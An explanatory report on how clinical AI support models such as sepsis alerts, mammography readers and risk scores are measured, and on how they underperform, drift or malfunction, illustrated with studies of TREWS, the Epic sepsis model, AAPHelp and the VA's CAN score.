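# When deployed AI in health and care gets worse: drift, underperformance and harm to patients

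## What a support model does and how its accuracy is measured

A support model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose output informs a decision about a person's care, or that advises the person directly. Hospitals, clinics and care services use these models to estimate which patients are at risk, read scans, help decide who gets which care, and answer people's questions about their health. A doctor or nurse usually still makes the decision, and the model supplies a number, a mark on an image or a piece of text that may influence it.

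A support model may be less accurate from the first day than its makers promised or its users need (underperformance). It may lose accuracy after it goes into use, as patients, treatments or equipment change (drift). A broken data feed or a wrong setting may corrupt its output or stop it from arriving (malfunction). Recognising any of these problems requires knowing what the output is for and what counts as correct.

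### Four kinds of support model

Many hospital models calculate a risk score that can trigger an alert. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitors adult hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. When a patient's estimated risk is high enough, TREWS adds a flag to the patient's record.

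According to Lund University, the AI scan reader in Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. In traditional screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The model also marked suspicious findings on the image.

Other scores help doctors allocate care. ADNEX, for example, estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that doctors outside a cancer centre can use it to decide whether to refer a woman to one, and that surgeons at the centre can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery.

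When a chatbot advises patients, no professional reviews its answer before the patient reads it. Someone at home with chest pain may be told to call an ambulance or to wait until morning. The chatbot may not show a score, but its accuracy can be measured in a similar way, by counting how many of the people who needed urgent care were told to seek it.

### One alert, from record to outcome

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers the use of TREWS at five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020, in enough detail to trace what happens to a single alert.

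TREWS takes laboratory results, vital signs, notes, and the patient's history of illness, procedures and medication from the electronic health record and turns them into a risk score. It issues an alert only if the score passes a threshold. Before each hospital went live, the developers ran the model on that hospital's past records and chose the threshold that would have caught 80% of its sepsis cases. The model itself was the same at every hospital. For a time the alerts ran unseen by staff while the technical team checked how many there were.

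Once live, an alert appears as an icon in the clinician's patient list and does not interrupt anyone. A doctor or advanced practice provider who clicks on it sees the factors behind the alert, the state of any sepsis treatment, and a question about whether the patient has sepsis. They can confirm, dismiss or pause the alert, or leave the question unanswered, and treatment is a separate decision.

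Staff can ignore or overrule the model at several points. TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of the flagged visits, though for only 53% within an hour, and they confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The researchers later applied a definition of sepsis to the records and found 9,805 visits that met it. The model flagged 8,033 of these visits (82%) and staff confirmed 5,388, so only about 55% of sepsis cases were both flagged and confirmed. The true effect on care was probably better than that, since staff could treat a patient without entering anything in the tool.

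Staff were more likely to dismiss an alert for a patient who did have sepsis if the patient lacked key symptoms, was younger or had a severe acute illness, or if the alert came during an evening or night shift. A warning might help most in some of these cases. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at one of the hospitals. One emergency doctor said the system "can't help you with what it can't see," and the doctors said they relied on their own judgment when they disagreed with it.

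A model's accuracy matters little to patients if staff don't read its alerts. A response rate of 89% is unusual, and the same interview study puts the typical range at 6–45% of alerts. The 2026 comment *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that in 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from a sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records.

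### The measures, in one example

Suppose a hospital runs a risk model on 10,000 patients, of whom 500 will deteriorate. The model flags 80% of those 500 and 10% of the 9,500 who will stay stable.

| | Deteriorate | Stay stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags, here 950 of 9,500, or 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 400 of 1,350, or about 30%. Roughly seven in ten alerts are therefore false, even though the model flags only one stable patient in ten, because there are 19 stable patients for every patient in danger.

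Overall accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, is a poor measure here. The model classifies 8,950 of the 10,000 patients correctly, or 89.5%. A rule that flagged nobody would classify 9,500 correctly but miss every patient who deteriorated.

Real figures can be close to those in the example. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared a sepsis model from Bayesian Health, a company founded by one of the developers of TREWS. The summary published by the FDA (2026) covers 7,732 hospital visits, about 3% of them with sepsis. Sensitivity was 79.4% and the false positive rate was 10.5%. By the summary's counts, about 19% of flagged visits involved sepsis, compared with 30% in the example, mainly because sepsis was rarer than deterioration is in the example. Only 11.7% of individual flags were correct, a lower share because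 one patient can set off several flags. The model also missed a target set in advance, which required the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to exceed 80%. It was 74.2%. The FDA cleared the device based on its overall performance.

All these measures depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more of the 500 but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement about how much harm each kind of error does. Van Calster and colleagues note that doctors often use a threshold of 10% for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%.

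A measure called net benefit accounts for this trade-off. If nine false alarms do as much harm as one correct alert does good, the 950 false alarms in the example cancel about 106 of the 400 correct alerts, leaving a score of about 294. Flagging nobody scores zero and flagging everybody scores well below zero, so the model is worth using with this weighting. If each false alarm led to a dangerous operation, false alarms would need more weight, and the model might no longer be worth using.

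Two further measures are calculated from the scores themselves, before any threshold is applied. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk deteriorate, and the predicted risks for all 10,000 patients add up to about 500. If they added up to 400, the model would be underestimating risk. ADNEX underestimated risk when researchers tested it on 894 women examined between 2015 and 2019. There were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

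The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect ranking. ADNEX scored 0.91 in the same test, so it ranked women well while understating their risk. Van Calster and colleagues use an extreme case to show that ranking is separate from the accuracy of the probabilities. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUC would stay the same, but even a woman who almost certainly has cancer would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. They conclude that there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful, although developers often put the AUC first when they describe a model.

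### The true outcome often comes late, or never

Every cell in the table depends on knowing which patients deteriorated. Nobody knows this at the time of the alert, and for some patients nobody ever finds out.

In breast screening, it can take two years to learn that a reading missed a cancer. Missed cancers show up as interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last. The MASAI trial therefore reported how many cancers the AI-supported readings found well before it could report how many they missed. The later results were reassuring. Among 105,934 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). But if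 a scan reader began missing tumours today, the change might not appear in these figures for a year or more.

Sepsis poses a different difficulty, because experts disagree on how to identify it afterwards. Bedside staff confirmed 10,644 TREWS alerts, but only 5,388 of those patients met the definition of sepsis applied to the records. The model's positive predictive value over the same period was about 25% when judged by the records (of all flagged visits) and 38% when judged by the staff (of evaluated alerts). For the Bayesian Health device, a computer first screened out the visits with no sign of infection and organ failure, and physicians then judged the rest one by one. Few hospitals could do such a careful review every month.

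Some outcomes never reach the people measuring a model's accuracy. A patient may go home and fall ill in another city, or a person whom a chatbot told to wait may never write again. Unflagged patients may also get fewer tests, so their illnesses are less likely to be recorded, and the model's misses then look like correct decisions not to alert. Successful treatment can also make a correct alert look false.

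### What a working model may achieve

The best-known evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives comes from the TREWS outcome study, which Adams and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. In this prospective cohort study, the researchers followed patients as the system ran and did not randomly assign them to groups. According to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Another 2026 review, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, reports that when staff confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) than when they did not, a relative reduction of 18.7%.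 These figures imply that about 14 in 100 patients died with prompt confirmation and 18 in 100 without it.

Earlier antibiotic treatment is a plausible mechanism. In the companion study, Henry and colleagues found that prompt confirmation was associated with a first antibiotic order 1.85 hours earlier, and early antibiotics improve survival in sepsis.

The comparison has limits. Every patient in it had an alert, so it compares a prompt response with a slow or negative one and gives little direct evidence about having no model. Some patients would have been treated quickly even without an alert. Staff decisions, rather than random assignment, determined each patient's group. Staff dismissed more alerts for patients with severe acute illness, who were more likely to die regardless, and this would make the model look better than it is. They also dismissed more alerts for patients without the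 usual symptoms, some of whom may have been less ill, and this would make it look worse. Statistical adjustment accounts only for differences the researchers measured. Johns Hopkins and two of the developers also stand to earn money from the technology.

Later accounts of the result tend to omit these caveats. The company's announcement of its clearance, Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, states that patients are "18% less likely to die" when clinicians act on its alerts in time. The comment that reported the 13% response rate calls the study a trial, which it was not.

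Randomised studies of other sepsis alerts also found faster treatment. In one, with 598 emergency patients, a flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients treated within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The effect on survival is less certain. The 2026 scoping review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* includes one study with random or individual allocation that found lower mortality, and another that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. Most AI products have no comparable evidence. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only three of 1,357 AI-enabled devices with US authorisation had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

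A good alert probably brings treatment forward and may prevent some deaths, provided the hospital responds to it. In the 10,000-patient example, switching it off would spare staff 950 false alarms but also lose them 400 correct ones. They would notice many of those 400 patients unaided, but some of them later than they do now. Withdrawing a model also creates extra work if a hospital has reorganised around it. AI support in the MASAI trial cut radiologists' reading by 44%, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI: Fewer missed cancer cases in breast cancer screening*. A service that went back to two readers for every mammogram would therefore need almost 80% more reading than it does with the model, from a specialty that is already short of staff.

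## Underperformance, drift and malfunction

A hospital that notices too many wrong alerts needs to know what kind of failure is causing them, because withdrawing a useful model means losing its benefits. If a data feed has broken, someone has to repair it. If the patients have changed, adjusting the model's scores may be enough. A model that never worked at that hospital probably needs replacing.

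Underperformance, drift and malfunction can occur separately or together. A model that has always performed poorly is underperforming but has not drifted. If a model's performance slips from excellent to adequate, it has drifted but is still good enough to use. A malfunction is a fault in the software, data feed or settings around the model, and it can cause a sudden loss of accuracy that looks like drift.

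Three questions help to separate malfunction, underperformance and drift. The first is whether the model is receiving and delivering what its designers intended. It makes sense to start there because engineers can check this without waiting for patients' outcomes, and a fault here distorts every other measurement. The second is whether the model ever performed well at this hospital, which only a local test from around the time it went live can show. The third is whether its performance, measured in the same way, has changed since then. A hospital that skipped the early test may find that its model is poor today but be unable to tell whether it has declined.

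### How the data can shift

Drift often begins with a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. Let x stand for everything the model receives about a patient, such as age, pulse and laboratory results, and let y stand for the outcome, with y = 1 if the patient deteriorates and y = 0 if not. P(x, y) is then the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome among the hospital's patients. It can be split in two ways:

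P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) describes the mix of patients, and P(y | x), which a risk model is designed to estimate, is the risk for a patient with particular data. P(y) is how common the outcome is, and P(x | y) describes the data of patients with and without the outcome.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. A hospital might start to admit more elderly people, while the risk for a patient of any given age and condition stays as it was. This alone can alter a model's results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested an Epic sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals. Among patients under 34, the model flagged 35% of those with sepsis and fewer than 1% of those without. Among patients over 69, it flagged 67% and 32% at the same threshold. If a hospital's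 intake grew older, the same model would therefore produce many more false alarms. The problem is worse if few patients in the training data resemble the new ones, because the model has little basis for its estimates.

In prevalence shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Influenza is more common in winter, but a person who has it may look much like a person who has it in summer. Bayes' rule shows the effect on risk:

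P(y=1 | x) / P(y=0 | x) = [P(x | y=1) / P(x | y=0)] × [P(y=1) / P(y=0)]

Only the second bracket changes. Suppose the number of patients who deteriorate falls from 500 in 10,000 to 250. The second bracket drops from 500/9,500 to 250/9,750, so every patient's odds are multiplied by about 0.49. A patient whose risk was 20% now has a risk of about 11%, but the model's estimate is still 20%. The model is now miscalibrated, but it ranks patients as well as before, and its sensitivity and false positive rate at a fixed threshold are unchanged. Applying the same correction to every score would fix the calibration.

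*Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) defines concept drift as a change in P(y | x), so that the same patient data now mean a different risk. Taken literally, this definition includes prevalence shift, which also changes P(y | x), so the term is clearer if kept for changes that remain after allowing for prevalence. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Older tests detected it almost only after a heart attack, while newer, more sensitive tests also detect it in several other conditions. A model trained on the old tests will overestimate the risk of a heart attack for some patients and not for others, so no single correction applied to every patient's score will fix their ranking by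 risk.

Different kinds of drift are rarely easy to tell apart in real data. Duckworth and colleagues trained a model on emergency visits to Southampton General Hospital to predict which patients would be admitted. Its AUC fell from 0.856 before the COVID-19 pandemic to 0.826 during it. But its average precision, which summarises positive predictive value across thresholds, rose because a larger share of the people who came were ill enough to be admitted. The researchers could not tell whether AUC fell because the mix of patients had changed or because the relationship between patients' data and admission had changed.

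### The more dangerous change is harder to see

The example of the hospital with 10,000 patients shows how misleading the visible figures can be. In the table's second column of figures, the number of patients who deteriorate falls from 500 to 250, while the model's sensitivity stays at 80%. In the third, 500 patients deteriorate and sensitivity falls to 60%. The false positive rate is 10% throughout.

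| | Original | Half as many cases | Lower sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| Correct alerts | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| False alerts | 950 | 975 | 950 |
| All alerts | 1,350 | 1,175 | 1,250 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 30% | 17% | 24% |
| Missed patients | 100 | 50 | 200 |

When cases halve, staff soon notice that far fewer alerts are worth acting on. They may complain that the model has broken, although it detects illness as well as before and misses fewer people. When sensitivity falls, the number of alerts drops by only 7% and about a quarter are still correct, so staff may see little change even though twice as many patients deteriorate without a warning.

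Missed patients trigger no alert, so to find the extra misses the hospital would have to look among the patients the model did not flag, where the share who deteriorate has risen from 1.2% to 2.3%. A reviewer who picked 100 of those records at random would expect to find about two missed patients instead of one, which is far too small a difference to show that misses have increased. False alarms still matter, since staff who see too many may stop responding. But a hospital that tracks only its alerts will tend to react to false alarms rather than to the more serious problem of missed patients.

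### Poor from the start: the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had produced a score every 15 minutes during these stays.

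Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the stays. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. The model also added little to what staff already knew, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

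Epic replied in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that the analysis had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the threshold was low, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses better. It added that customers could see the full formula. The point about the threshold is weak, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but could only have added to the 67% of cases missed, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Tuning might have helped more, though the study can't show how much.

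Much of the gap between the two sets of figures comes from what each side counted as sepsis, and when. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong by its own definition, but he considered the definition of little use to hospitals or patients. That seems right for an early warning system, since an alert is too late if the doctor already suspects sepsis. Researchers in a later study had a related concern, suspecting that some of the model's inputs already reflected clinicians' suspicions, according to Michigan Engineering's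 *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

The Michigan study fits underperformance better than drift, because it covers a single period of about ten months and does not show that the model had ever done well there. Results elsewhere were similar on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies of the model's first version and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. The model may also have drifted. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the news outlet STAT in which the model's predictive value fell significantly over time.

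*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (Siwicki) describes a more favourable study at MetroHealth in Cleveland, which found faster antibiotic treatment and better outcomes with Epic's sepsis warnings. A model that ranks patients poorly on average can still help at a hospital that uses its alerts well.

### What the second version achieves

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company also replaced its old definition of sepsis with an international one, Sepsis-3. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The first version kept running in the background, so the researchers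 could compare the two on the same patients.

The new version performed better at all four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. All four had tuned the model locally. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

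The second version's measured performance also depends on how researchers score its predictions. Tuttle and colleagues tested it without local training and first used one score per hospital stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. This method gave an AUC of 0.86. When they checked each hour whether a recent score correctly predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%. Clinicians face alerts one at a time, so the hourly figures are probably closer to their experience. Both AUCs come from the same model and the same patients, so someone who used the first method one year and the second the next could mistake the difference for drift.

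### A computer program from the 1970s

Doctors met these problems half a century ago. In the early 1970s, Tim de Dombal's team at the University of Leeds built AAPHelp, a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. Clinicians recorded the patient's symptoms on a paper form, and the program calculated the probability of each possible diagnosis. In a 1971 test on roughly 300 patients in Leeds, it was right in 91.8% of cases and did better than senior clinicians. When de Dombal's group tried it at Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen in 1976, its accuracy was 65%. "Mind the Gap", a 2024 essay by Andrew Lea and David Jones in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, recounts this history, and the blog *A Country Doctor Reads* quotes a long passage from it.

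AAPHelp used the second way of splitting P(x, y). It combined the frequency of each disease with the frequency of each symptom among people who had that disease, using figures from Leeds. Lea and Jones describe several reasons why these figures didn't suit Copenhagen. Pancreatitis looked different there, possibly because people drank differently, so P(x | y) had changed. The Danish hospital included patients with urinary stones or infected fallopian tubes, whom the Leeds data left out, so the list of possible outcomes was different. Patients in the two cities also described their pain differently, which affected what clinicians wrote on the form.

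*Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a 15-year evaluation of AAPHelp at a Scottish centre, where the program's accuracy fell from 78% to 55% while resident doctors' accuracy held steady. One co-author, who had worked on AAPHelp, recalled an unpublished finding that doctors gradually stopped using it for obvious cases. If so, part of the decline came from the program being given harder cases, and it may have been no worse than before on any particular kind of patient.

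Researchers disagreed about whether the approach could be made to work. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) compared two versions of the program with clinicians on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The original was right 48–59% of the time, an amended version 56–62% and the clinicians 65%. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. The Leeds team went on to use larger and more varied data from several countries, and in studies with more than 15,000 patients, accuracy then differed much less between sites. The broader data seem to have made the program easier to transfer between hospitals, but they would not protect its accuracy from later changes at any one hospital.

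### Technology, population and behaviour

The formal types of shift describe what has changed in the data, but a hospital also has to find the cause. Finlayson and colleagues sort causes into three groups in a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The figures in the table come from the supplement to that letter.

| Group | What may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Scanners, laboratory tests, coding systems, record software | When US records moved to a new set of diagnosis codes, one in six diagnostic categories became more than 20% more or less common at once |
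| Population and setting | Patient mix, type of hospital, treatments, how common a disease is | A model for rheumatoid arthritis had an AUC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public one |
| Behaviour | Payment rules, patients' habits, the ordering of tests, definitions of disease, reliance on the model | After new US sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold |

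The groups don't match the formal types, and one cause can produce more than one shift. The new sepsis codes raised the recorded prevalence almost overnight, while recorded mortality among these patients fell, which suggests hospitals had begun to apply the label to milder cases. If so, P(x | y) changed along with P(y). Treatment can change the link between inputs and outcome. For example, models of heart disease risk became miscalibrated as more people took statins, which lower cholesterol.

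Some causes of underperformance are hard to guess from the model's purpose. A model that read X-rays for hip fractures relied on the type of scanner, and its accuracy dropped significantly when researchers compared images from similar scanners. Surgeons' ink marks on the skin changed the specificity of a melanoma model by up to 40%. In one analysis of hospital records, the time a doctor ordered a laboratory test was often more informative than the result, so a new routine for ordering blood tests could change risk scores even if patients' health stayed the same.

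Under the letter's proposal, clinicians report when a model's output conflicts with their own judgement, and a hospital committee looks for the cause. This worked at Michigan in April 2020, when the committee switched off the Epic model because the pandemic had caused spurious alerts. It is less likely to work when the model misses a patient, because clinicians then have no alert to disagree with. The last cause the letter lists is the model itself. It can change how staff behave, and their treatment decisions can then change the outcomes it predicts (performativity).

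### Hard cases

Finlayson and colleagues use "malfunction" for almost any failure that follows a shift in the data. A narrower meaning is more useful because it separates faults that engineers can repair from changes in medicine. In one of their examples, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital switched to record software that stored the same measurements in a slightly different form. This was a malfunction, because the patients were the same and a change to the data input allowed the model to work with both systems. Retraining the model on the altered data might have hidden the fault. Their example of the new troponin tests is drift, because the laboratory reports a true result and the feed delivers it correctly, but the meaning of the result has changed.

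AAPHelp underperformed in Copenhagen rather than drifting, because it had been accurate elsewhere but never there. When a model does badly from its first day at a new hospital, the cause is the distribution shift between the two hospitals. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first Epic model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. If a hospital already using a model merges with a rural clinic and the model's accuracy then falls, that is drift, even though the new patients may differ from the old ones just as patients differ between two hospitals. Testing before launch can catch underperformance that exists from the start, but detecting drift requires continued measurement.

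A model can also underperform in a way its designers know about. The second Epic model gives unreliable scores in the first hour of care until a blood count is available, and Epic advises ignoring them. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria during that hour without a blood count, so Wong, Currey and colleagues had to exclude them from their results. This is underperformance for patients who become ill that quickly, but not a malfunction, because the software was working as its designers intended. The published AUC leaves these cases out.

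The definitions of underperformance, drift and malfunction are hardest to apply when a guideline redefines the disease. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second Epic model silently on 198,494 hospital visits and judged the same scores by three definitions in current use. Under Sepsis-3, which the hospitals had used to train the model, 2.9% of visits involved sepsis and the AUC was 0.89. The figures were 1.2% and 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, and 2.0% and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance.

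If a hospital switched from the first of these definitions to the third, its model's AUC would immediately fall by 0.04, with no change in the model, the patients or their care. Formally this is concept drift, because changing the definition of y changes P(y | x). The switch puts no patient in more danger, though if the new definition better identifies who needs treatment, the model had been missing some of those people all along. The hospital can check the cause of the fall by scoring the model on the same months under both definitions. If accuracy is steady under the old one, the apparent decline comes from the change of definition.

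## When patients, practice or equipment change

Researchers can measure drift by running one unchanged model on patient data from several years and comparing its scores with the patients' outcomes. The largest study of this kind covers the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) calculates every week for the more than five million veterans in its primary care. The score ranks veterans by their risk of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. The VA uses it to plan care for high-risk patients and to report on the quality of its services.

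### A score that always flags one patient in ten

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines the score in 27.8 million yearly records from 7.2 million veterans. The version studied is a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, which was fitted to records from 2016 and which the VA put into use in January 2019. The researchers recalculated each patient's score for December of every year from 2016 to 2020 and checked who had entered hospital or died by the following March. They counted the top 10% of scores as flagged, a cut-off the VA uses in several operations.

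| Scores from December | Entered hospital or died within 90 days | Average predicted risk | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 48.4% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 3.8% | 48.2% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 47.4% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 3.9% | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 48.0% | 14.3% |

Positive predictive value fell from 18.3% in the first year to 14.3% in the last, so a nurse who contacted 100 flagged patients would have reached about four fewer who went on to be hospitalised or die. Sensitivity barely changed and the AUC was stable, so the score ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start.

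The drop in prevalence alone accounts for about 3.4 of the 4 percentage points by which positive predictive value fell. In 2016 the score flagged 48.4% of the veterans who had the outcome and 8.5% of those who did not. If it had kept those rates in 2020, when 2.97% of veterans had the outcome, it would have correctly flagged 0.484 × 2.97% = 1.44% of all patients and wrongly flagged 0.085 × 97.03% = 8.25%. Positive predictive value would then have been 1.44 / (1.44 + 8.25), or about 14.9%.

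The design of the score explains nearly all the rest. At its 2016 sensitivity and false positive rate, CAN would have flagged only 9.7% of patients, but it is a percentile rank, so the top 10% are always flagged. Almost all the extra patients flagged stayed out of hospital. If sensitivity stays at 48.4% and 10% of patients are flagged, positive predictive value is 14.4%, very close to what the researchers measured. Flagging a fixed 10% also raises the false positive rate from 8.5% to 8.8%. Kolla and colleagues calculate that this rise amounts to 18,288 additional false positives, a small part of the roughly 470,000 in 2020. The number of veterans the score missed fell from about 108,000 to 85,000 because fewer had the outcome.

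Kolla and colleagues link the decline to the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how often people went to hospital. The dates only partly support this. The largest drop, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. Follow-up for the 2019 scores ended in March 2020, so the pandemic could have affected only its last few weeks. The researchers analysed 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020 separately, and this drop falls between the two periods. They found no significant drift in the earlier period and a fall of 1.4 points in the later one. They note that better data and new diagnostic criteria can also change how common an outcome appears, and something similar may have happened in 2019.

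Calibration did get worse. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, which was nearly right in 2016 but about a quarter too high in 2020. The error mattered most among patients with the highest predicted risks, the group that the VA acts on. Staff who see only a patient's rank would not notice the error, but anyone who relied on the predicted probability would overestimate the patient's risk.

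The change also affected a measure of palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms of serious illness. Several VA offices track the share of high-risk veterans who have a palliative care visit. The share was 2.9% in 2018, 2.6% in 2019 and 2.8% in 2020. Among the flagged patients who had a visit, however, the proportion who neither entered hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. A manager comparing the yearly shares would not have known that the group of patients had changed. The visits may still have helped, since people can benefit from palliative care even if they have no crisis in the next three months.

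Nineteen of the score's inputs had shifted noticeably, mostly during the pandemic. For example, veterans had fewer office visits and more remote ones, and the pattern of laboratory results and vital signs changed. The researchers tried to correct the drift by refitting the model to the 2016 data without the shifted inputs, but performance declined as much as before. This makes sense if the main cause was a change in prevalence, because removing an input does not change how many people fall ill or how many the score must flag. The researchers did not test for concept drift, so the same patient data may also have come to indicate a different risk.

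### More alerts in emptier hospitals

A sudden change in patients can be obvious to staff even when nobody knows how it has affected a model's accuracy. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first Epic sepsis model at four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They compared the hospitals before and after each one's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that date, the 24 hospitals together averaged 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, while alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert had gone from 9% to 21%.

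The drop in patient numbers could explain part of that increase without any change in the model or in any individual patient. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the people who stayed away were healthier than those who remained. If none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, the count would have stayed at 953 and the share would have risen to 14%. This is roughly what happened in the second week after the first case, when there were about 1,500 fewer patients than before and still about 900 alerts a day. The further 410 alerts a day came later, as COVID-19 patients filled the wards.

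The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported too many of them. The timing matches the rise in alert counts, so the increase the nurses reported was real, but the counts do not show that the alerts were wrong. More than a quarter of patients admitted in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have pointed to people in serious danger. Sensitivity and positive predictive value could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The study also did not follow what happened to Michigan's patients once the alerts stopped.

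Pausing the alerts could still have been sensible, because even a correct alert takes up a nurse's time, and hospitals had little to spare in April 2020. Wong and colleagues add that many existing routines for responding to sepsis alerts assume a bacterial infection, so they may not have entirely suited patients with COVID-19 even when the alerts were accurate.

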